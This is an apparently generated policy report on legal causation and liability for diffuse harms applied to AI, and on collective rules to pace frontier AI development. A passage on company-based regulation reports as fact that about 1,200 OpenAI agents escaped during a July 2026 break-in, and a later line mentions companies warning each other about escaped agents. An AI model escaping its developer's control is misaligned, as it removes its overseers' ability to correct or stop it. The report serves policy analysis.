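Sometimes a victim can show that one of several companies caused the injury, but not which one. From the 1940s to 1971, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. It caused cancer in some of the daughters born from those pregnancies. About 200 companies had sold DES, and by the time the daughters fell ill, few could find out which one had made the pills their mothers took.

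In an older California case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and one shot hit him in the eye. The court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that his shot hadn't caused it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California declined to extend that rule to DES, because only five of the 200 companies were before the court and perhaps none of them had made the pills in question. It created *market-share liability* instead. If the victim sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays in proportion to its own share unless it can prove that it did not make those pills.

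Suppose a victim's losses come to $1 million and she sues three companies that made 90% of the DES her mother might have taken.

| Company | Market share | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $450,000 |
| B | 30% | $300,000 |
| C | 15% | $150,000 |
| Companies not sued | 10% | Nothing |

The daughter receives $900,000. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California confirmed that the three companies she sued do not have to pay the rest of her damages. None of them is more likely than not to have made the pills her mother took, so none would have been liable under the ordinary test. Across 1,000 similar cases, though, company A would pay $450 million, about the amount of harm its own pills did.

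Three judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay for an injury it probably did not cause. That is true of any single case, and the majority's answer works only if many victims sue. New York's highest court went further. As Wright and Puppe recount, it refused to release companies that could prove they had not made a particular victim's pills, because doing so would upset the match between each company's total payments and the total harm it did.

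Market-share liability suits only a narrow range of cases. All the companies in *Sindell* used the same formula, so a pill's danger did not depend on who made it. The court also did not define a "substantial" share of the market, and in 1985 the Supreme Court of California held that a single company with 10% was not enough. AI models differ much more than DES pills, and computer logs will often show which one a person used. The rule would fit best if a criminal had used one of several near-identical copies of an open-weight model and nobody could tell which. Even then, market shares are hard to calculate for something people download free.

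### Paying for a share of the risk

British courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes decades after a person breathes it in. Many victims had worked for several employers who had carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and scientists could not show whose asbestos had caused the cancer. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that victims could sue any employer that had *materially increased the risk* of the disease, without proving whose asbestos had caused it.

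In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords then had to decide how much each employer should pay. One of the victims, Mr Patterson, had four employers. Two of them, which accounted for 83.22% of the time he was exposed, had gone bankrupt, as had their insurers. The judges decided that an employer held liable only for creating a risk should pay only for its share of that risk. On losses of £100,000, the two surviving employers would have paid about £8,400 each, and the family would not have received the other £83,200.

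Parliament reversed this within months, but only for mesothelioma. Liability is now *joint and several*, so the victim can recover the full £100,000 from any one of the careless employers. That employer can ask the others to contribute, but must cover their shares if they are bankrupt. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held a company liable for all of Enid Costello's losses, although its factory had added only 18% to the asbestos she breathed from the general environment, or about 15% of her total exposure.

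Under either version, the possible causes must work in the same way. The House of Lords said the exception would not cover a lung cancer that might have come from asbestos or smoking. In an earlier case, it had refused to help a baby whose blindness had five different possible causes, only one of which was a doctor's mistake. By the same reasoning, the exception would be little use to the victims of an epidemic that might have come from an AI-assisted terrorist, a laboratory leak or an infected animal.

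Outside such exceptions, a victim who has only statistics usually has to show that the defendant more than doubled the risk. Suppose a product raises the risk of an injury from 10% to 18%. Of every 18 people injured, ten would have been injured anyway, so the chance that the product injured any particular one is 44%, and all 18 would lose in court. If the product raised the risk to 25%, the chance would be 60%, and all 25 people injured would win. An AI company whose model adds less danger than its rivals' models already pose could therefore do a great deal of harm without any victim being able to prove that the model caused their injury. Judging the company's safety by marginal risk gives it a similar advantage.

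### Too small to matter, or sure to be replaced

The same arguments have come up in climate cases. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several American states sued the Environmental Protection Agency for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that the cars contributed too little to matter and that growing emissions from China and India would offset any reduction. The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the states could sue. It said that a cut in American emissions would slow the global increase whatever happened elsewhere, and that American transport produced over 6% of the world's carbon dioxide. The dissenters thought the link between new cars and Massachusetts's eroding coast was too speculative.

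In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, although the country produces only about 0.5% of the global total. The judges held that each state must do its part and that no reduction is negligible, because each one preserves some of the amount the world can still safely emit. This reasoning is sound for a harm that grows with every tonne emitted, but less convincing for a danger that one careless actor can cause alone.

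A mining company made the replacement argument in the New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019), which was deciding whether to allow a new coal mine near the Australian town of Gloucester. The company said that steelmakers would otherwise buy coal from another mine, perhaps in a country with weaker environmental rules. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* calls this the drug dealer's defence. Chief Judge Brian Preston found that the company had not proved its claim. He also found the argument logically flawed, since an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine might cause it instead.

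His point about evidence is the stronger of the two, because other mines are unlikely to replace every tonne. Losing a mine usually raises the price of coal slightly, so some buyers use less. The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests because, according to Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions*, the court refused the mine mainly for social and economic reasons.

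Other courts have accepted such arguments. According to Mondaq, several earlier Australian decisions did, including one about the Alpha mine in Queensland. In 2016 an appeal court let stand a finding that the mine would not raise global emissions, because power stations would otherwise burn coal from elsewhere. In 2013 a US federal appeals court threw out a case about five oil refineries in Washington State because it considered their effect on the climate too small to trace. In 2024 a Dutch appeal court declined to order Shell to cut emissions from the fuels it sells by a fixed percentage. Shell could have complied by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, which other traders would then have sold instead.

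These rulings conflict less than they seem, because the courts were asked for different things. An order to stop doing something is useful only if it changes what happens next, so a judge has good reason to ask whether someone else would do the same thing instead. A claim for compensation for past harm depends only on what the defendant actually did. A German court made this distinction in May 2025, in a Peruvian farmer's case against the energy company RWE. The farmer wanted RWE to pay about 0.4% of the cost of protecting his house from a glacial lake flood, in line with its share of historical industrial emissions. The court dismissed his claim because a flood was unlikely to reach the house, but accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe its proportional share.

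The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion that is not directly binding, takes a similar approach to governments. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a state can be found in breach of its climate obligations without proof that it caused damage. Causation must be proved only when another state seeks reparation, and the existence of other contributors is then no excuse. The claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Defining State obligations in a warming world* divides this into two steps, first linking an event or trend to human-caused climate change and then linking the damage to a particular state or group of states.

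The judges conceded that the causal link is "more tenuous" than for local pollution but denied that it is impossible to prove. Foster (2025) says the court sketched a way to prove it, though no state has yet obtained a payment this way. Such proof depends on measurements that don't exist for AI risk. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) quotes the court's view that science can determine each state's total contribution to emissions, but nobody can calculate a company's contribution to the risk of an AI catastrophe in that way.

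### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer had replaced mechanical safety devices with faulty software and was slow to believe hospitals' reports. Nissenbaum also warned that people would use the computer as a scapegoat.

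Many parties can contribute to harm from an AI system. Suppose a developer trains a general model, and a second company adapts it to recommend drug doses. A clinic starts using the system, and a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms. The system recommends more than twice the right dose, nobody notices the error, and the patient is badly hurt.

If the harm required all four contributions, all four actors pass the but-for test, and the law could hold them all liable. But the patient still has to show who was at fault, and each actor may have reasonably relied on the others. The developer expected the second company to test the model for medical use, and that company expected the clinic to check the doses.

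The law is weaker when people are at fault for failing to act. Suppose the second company should have built in a warning for unusual doses and the clinic should have assigned a pharmacist to read such warnings, but neither did. If only the company had done its part, nobody would have read the warning, and if only the clinic had, there would have been no warning to read. As with the two fires, neither failure made a difference by itself. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts that hold both fire-starters liable mostly hold neither party liable for omissions like these. This is a serious gap for AI, where many of the likely faults are missing safeguards.

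If a later person freely and intentionally causes the harm, courts often treat that act as breaking the chain of causation from earlier contributors. A nurse's slip would not break the chain because it is unintentional. A criminal who tricks a model into writing malicious code might break it, unless the developer had a duty to guard against that kind of misuse.

### What current law says about AI

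The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers are liable for defects even if they took reasonable care. In the example, the company that sells the dosing system is its manufacturer, and the developer may be liable too if its model was a defective component. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer. The patient can claim the whole amount from any one of those liable, and the nurse's mistake does not reduce what they owe.

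The directive also eases the patient's burden of proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court can presume it unless the company proves otherwise. But only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data. Free open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, so the directive might not cover some open-weight models.

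The clinic falls outside the directive because it only used the product. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims sue users and others for carelessness. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the defendant's fault led to what the AI did. The European Commission saw no prospect of agreement, so it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October. Claims against clinics therefore still depend on each country's rules.

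The United States relies mainly on state law and the courts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son proceed. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. She also found it plausible that Google was liable, both as a component maker and for assisting Character.AI. This mattered for the problem of many hands because it kept a much richer contributor in the case. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who had caused the death.

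Causation is also in dispute in the lawsuit that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed against OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his suicide and pointed to his earlier suicidal thoughts and his breaches of its terms of use. With the first argument, OpenAI claims that the harm might have happened anyway, and with the second it blames a later actor.

A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, could be liable for discrimination as an agent of the employers who used the software. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. A supplier may therefore find it harder to argue that only its customers made the decisions. California has also barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from treating it as Nissenbaum's scapegoat. Since January 2026, they cannot defend themselves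 by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

### When the harm is too large to compensate

All these rules assume that somebody can pay afterwards. Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. A precaution that costs $2 billion and removes the risk would be well worth the money for society but not for the company. In the worst disasters there might be no court left to hear a claim, and the threat of a lawsuit would then have no effect.

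One proposal is to hold developers of the most dangerous systems liable even if they were careful, as the law already does for blasting with explosives. Victims would not have to prove fault, but they would still have to prove causation, and a developer could not pay more than it has.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when a company causes a smaller accident, courts also charge it for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose the same reckless conduct has a 10% chance of causing an accident that the company could pay for, and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe that it could not. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. A court could collect this only in the one case in ten where the smaller accident happens, so it would have to add $10 billion to the ordinary compensation.

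The arithmetic is right, but no court could estimate a 0.1% chance of catastrophe with much confidence, and an error of a factor of ten would change the payment by $9 billion or more. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the accident cost $100 million, the extra payment would be 100 times that. Such large penalties could also discourage the kind of disclosure that led Anthropic to discover its own incidents in 2026. The method fails if the catastrophe happens before any smaller accident.

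Compulsory insurance would at least make companies pay for some of the risk in advance, and insurers could charge careless companies more. Under American nuclear law, if an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers, the operators of all the others must contribute. This gives every operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety, which would be valuable among AI developers too. But the law caps the industry's total liability at about $16 billion, and Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ten times that amount. Insurers would have similar trouble with AI, since they have no record of past catastrophes to base prices on. They also could not cover the largest catastrophes, so the law has to address those before anyone is harmed.

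## What can rules aimed at one party achieve?

A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe can order one named company or state to stop, place a duty on everyone above some threshold of size or capability, or take the form of an agreement among all the parties that could cause the harm. How much each kind of rule achieves depends largely on the response of the parties it doesn't bind.

### Leakage

When a rule reduces a harmful activity in one place and the activity grows elsewhere as a result, economists call the growth *leakage*. They usually express it as a fraction of the original cut:

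net reduction = direct reduction × (1 − leakage)

If a country cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and other countries' emissions rise by 60 tonnes in response, leakage is 60% and the net reduction is 40 tonnes.

Estimates for climate policy are much lower. In 2014 the economists Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed 25 studies and found average leakage of 14%, or 6% if the country also charged for the carbon in its imports. But these figures come mostly from models of heavy industry, where moving a steelworks abroad is slow and expensive. A business can switch AI providers much faster.

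A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but the risk from AI work depends on who does it. If a rule stops work at one developer and 60% of that work moves to another that is twice as dangerous, leakage measured in risk is 120%, and total risk rises. Leakage can also be negative. In Gan's race model, rivals slow down a little when one company holds back, so total risk falls by more than the reduction in that company's own risk.

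### Three designs compared

| Design | What the authority must know | How parties can evade it | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against one named party | How much this party matters and who could replace it | Moving the work to a partner or affiliate, while customers switch to rivals | No good substitute is close |
| Duty above a threshold | A measurable quantity that tracks the danger | Staying just below the line, splitting up the work or leaving the territory | Nearly everyone who could do the harm is above the line |
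| Agreement binding all relevant parties | What every party is doing, including in secret | Refusing to join, or joining and cheating | Each party gains more from general restraint than from breaking it, and cheating is easy to detect |

Rules that cover more parties usually cause less leakage, because fewer parties remain outside to take up the work. Suppose five developers each do 20 units of risky work. If an order stops one of them and 60% of its work moves to others, the net cut is 8 units. If a rule makes four of them halve their work, the direct cut is 40 units, and if the fifth can take up only 20% of that, the net cut is 32. If all five agree to halve their work, the net cut is the full 50 units, unless one of them cheats or a newcomer enters.

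An order can still be the best choice in an emergency, because it doesn't require anyone to define a threshold or negotiate. The US government used this approach in the summer of 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release. The restriction on Anthropic had soon become an improvised rule that also covered OpenAI, and neither company could have read it in advance.

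### How the Montreal Protocol limited leakage

The best-known agreement to bind nearly everyone is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The United States and a few other countries had already acted on their own in the late 1970s, banning CFCs from most spray cans. World production fell for some years but returned to its earlier peak by the mid-1980s, mainly because other uses grew.

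The protocol could not take effect until at least 11 parties representing two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first countries to ratify did not have to cut back while most of the world carried on. Its members then banned imports of CFCs from countries that stayed out, and later extended the ban to some products containing them, such as refrigerators. A factory that moved to a non-member to escape the limits would have lost most of its export market. Non-members could avoid the import bans by showing that they met the same limits.

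Poorer countries had done little to deplete the ozone layer and could not easily afford substitutes for the chemicals responsible. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten more years to comply, and in 1990 its members created a fund to pay these countries' extra costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. The fund has since committed more than $4 billion. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

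Some leakage did occur. Production in developing countries grew during the ten extra years, and smugglers took some of the output to rich countries. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although no country admitted to making it. They traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted. The scientists could trace the emissions because CFCs stay in the air for decades and monitoring stations around the world measure them, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace.

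### What DuPont changed

DuPont, an American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, but it fought regulation for the next decade. In 1986 it began to support international limits. In early March 1988 its chairman was still telling US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, nine days after a panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over much of the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

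If DuPont alone had stopped making CFCs in 1986, its competitors could have taken many of its customers. If they had replaced 80% of its output, world production would have fallen by only 5%. By the time DuPont announced its exit in 1988, governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, and its first limits were due in 1989. DuPont's competitors could therefore expect limits on their own production, which would restrict how much of its output they could replace.

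DuPont's larger influence was probably political. Its support for a treaty split the industry's opposition, and its later decision to stop making CFCs made a complete ban look practical. In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to replace the original 50% cut in CFCs with a full phase-out.

DuPont's motives are still disputed. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and limits on all producers would create a market for more expensive substitutes that it was well placed to make. It had also shelved much of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, which suggests it would not invest without a rule. Either way, the prospect of a common rule made restraint much less costly for DuPont, the largest producer.

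### Duties on AI developers

No comparable treaty exists for AI. The closest equivalents are laws that place duties on every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations.

The EU AI Act defines *systemic risk* differently from this report, as a large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models. Under that definition, one company's model can pose a systemic risk regardless of what other developers do.

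| Law | Whom it covers | Whom it misses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Models kept out of the EU, most models used only inside a company, and military systems | Duties began in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine in August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
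| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Dangerous models that need less computation. The heavier duties also miss young companies with little revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | After amendments, mostly the same large developers as SB 53 | Much the same gaps, and universities doing research | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

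A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the European rules but not the American ones. The Commission can also add a model below its threshold if the model is capable enough, which matters because distillation can produce capable models with far less computation. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it is harmless.

The European rules require providers to test their models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A provider can't avoid the rules by moving its headquarters, because they apply to anyone who supplies the EU market. It would have to withhold the model from Europe, and that protects Europeans only if the model's dangerous effects stay outside Europe too.

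California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But each company writes its own plan, and the law sets no maximum level of risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its real policy in another document. The fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that makes $10 billion a year, while the EU can fine it up to 3%.

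The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before the law took effect, the governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, though developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours.

Congress could still override parts of the state laws. According to Mowshowitz's essay, Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed and opposes using it to weaken companies' liability for harm.

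### Regulating companies instead of models

A threshold that applies to each model separately gives developers a reason to split their training across several models. A company could train five models with 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and use them together. Each model would stay below the American threshold, although the total would be 4.5 times the threshold. Training computation also predicts capability less well than it used to, because models can now improve their answers by running for longer when someone uses them.

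In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for rules that apply to the whole company instead. A company's spending on AI research could trigger these rules. Regulators would then examine its security, internal experiments and decision-making, much as bank supervisors examine a whole bank rather than each loan.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is strong evidence for rules that apply before a product goes on sale. Roughly 95% of the 1,200 or so OpenAI agents that escaped were running an internal research model, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI said it had never intended to release that model. A rule that applied only when a product went on sale would not have covered most of the agents.

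Company-based rules, by contrast, could miss a small laboratory that trains a specialised model to design viruses, because it would spend far too little to qualify. Large companies might also move risky work to a separate firm unless the law counts affiliates together, as SB 53 does when it adds up revenue. A law that covered any developer meeting either test would miss fewer dangerous developers, but it would also burden some harmless ones.

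### The employees' letter

Such rules let each covered company move as fast as it likes, provided it completes the required steps. In 2026, several people who build AI began asking for collective limits on speed.

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published the Pacing the Frontier letter. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet and binds nobody. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks it had to be this restrained to attract so many people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter understated the danger.

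Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. In an early count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. The signatures are good evidence that employees at different companies share a concern about speed, but a small share of employees can't commit their employers to anything.

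### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wanted the extra time for alignment research and thought even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

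The proposal is more specific about the order of international agreements than about the speed limit itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the most achievable agreement was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and limiting AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still.

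In November Amodei outlined a five-part federal law. It would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI could take over its own development, and would pace progress more generally. He had already said that the main reason to prefer regulation is that it can bind developers who would never volunteer.

### The White House Accord

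On 29 September President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge.

Trump's "super intelligence" accord is one page long and nobody can enforce it in court, though he called it "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could comply while using very different standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"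 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police.

According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time. If Congress did so, six voluntary promises would become legal duties for every company above whatever threshold it chose.

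### Would collective limits protect the leading companies?

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply. It also questions the independence of METR, one of the evaluators, saying that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but objects to letting its current leader help set the pace.

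The government's way of consulting companies has added to the suspicion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting with the largest developers in August left smaller laboratories unhappy. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reports that lawmakers and some smaller companies have raised the same worry about an antitrust exemption.

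The charge is weak against SB 53, since its heavier duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. It is stronger against a speed limit, but the type of limit matters. Suppose one developer is at level 10 on a capability scale and another is at level 8. If neither may advance more than one level a year, the leader stays two levels ahead indefinitely. If neither may go beyond level 11 until safety improves, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. A cap on level therefore protects the leader much less, though it lets more developers reach the dangerous level.

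Critics also doubt that the companies sincerely want regulation. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, accuses technology companies of calling for regulation while paying lobbyists to oppose it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

### Would an agreement break competition law?

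The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors just to restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development this way, and that safety would then be no defence. An agreement to fund safety research together would carry much less legal risk if each company still chose its own timetable.

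A safety argument may do little to justify an agreement between competitors. In an older case, American engineers had agreed not to compete on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver. Two and a half weeks earlier, the sponsors of the Californian, New York and Illinois AI laws had called on the companies to immediately negotiate a framework for such coordination that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026,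 *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

Officials have been unwilling to grant a general antitrust exemption but say that companies can already work together on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy that allows companies to share information about cyberattacks. Because that policy covers technical warnings, it would help companies warn each other about escaped agents but wouldn't clearly allow them to agree on a pace of development.

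The relevant part of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company does not break it by deciding alone to slow down or by obeying a speed limit set by Congress. A voluntary agreement between competitors might break it, but is also the quickest way to bind several of them at once.

### Would it let China take the lead?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the standard objection in September: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Applied to a limit that binds only American companies, this is a claim about leakage. The claim is strongest if Chinese developers would soon match the work Americans gave up and their version would be more dangerous.

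Amodei answers that slowing from an extremely fast pace to a fairly fast one would give up little of the American lead. He would also keep the chip controls and do more to stop Chinese developers from distilling American models. His answer is plausible for a short delay, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. For a limit lasting a year or two, either China would have to agree to it or the United States would have to protect its lead much better than it has so far.

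In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the idea that each country does best by racing whatever the other does. They argue that the payoffs in the usual prisoner's dilemma leave out much of the danger that racing creates for the racer itself. In that dilemma, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each side gets more by racing in either case.

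Suppose each country that races also imposes a cost of 1.5 on both.

| | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | −1 |

A country now does better by racing only if its rival races. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below 50%. Bessent's conclusion would follow if China were certain to race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that is implausible. They add that each side can influence the other through cooperation and deterrence. The numbers are illustrative, and with a cost below 1 the situation is a prisoner's dilemma again.

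### Why act on one party at all?

A rule that binds one party can be worth having even when other parties offset most of its direct effect. One reason is that others may copy the rule. After Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and 17 days after the essay the White House Accord called for every signatory to have an external auditor or evaluator. The accord's version is weaker because it does not mention employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully delivered that access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. New York similarly rewrote its own law to match California's.

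Rules aimed at one party can also produce information that a wider agreement needs. The American ban on CFCs in most spray cans did not stop world CFC production from growing, but manufacturers found cheap alternatives, which weakened the claim that substitutes were impractical. Incident reports under SB 53 could similarly help other governments, because a failure at one developer often reveals a weakness that the rest share.

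If the party controls an input that others need, as ASML does with chipmaking machines, a rule for that party affects everyone who depends on that input.

Finally, restraint by one party can persuade a rival to do the same. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later, and the two countries removed thousands of warheads from deployment. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the weapons had lost much of their military purpose and both governments feared losing control of them as the Soviet Union broke up. The commitments did not provide for inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises.

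An earlier attempt at restraint without a treaty failed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but France, which had not joined them, held its first test in 1960. The Soviet Union cited the French tests when it resumed its own in 1961, although it had military reasons to resume anyway. An AI developer that hoped for a response like Gorbachev's would have to make its restraint public, say what it wanted from its rivals in return, and prevent a developer outside the arrangement from giving them an excuse to refuse.
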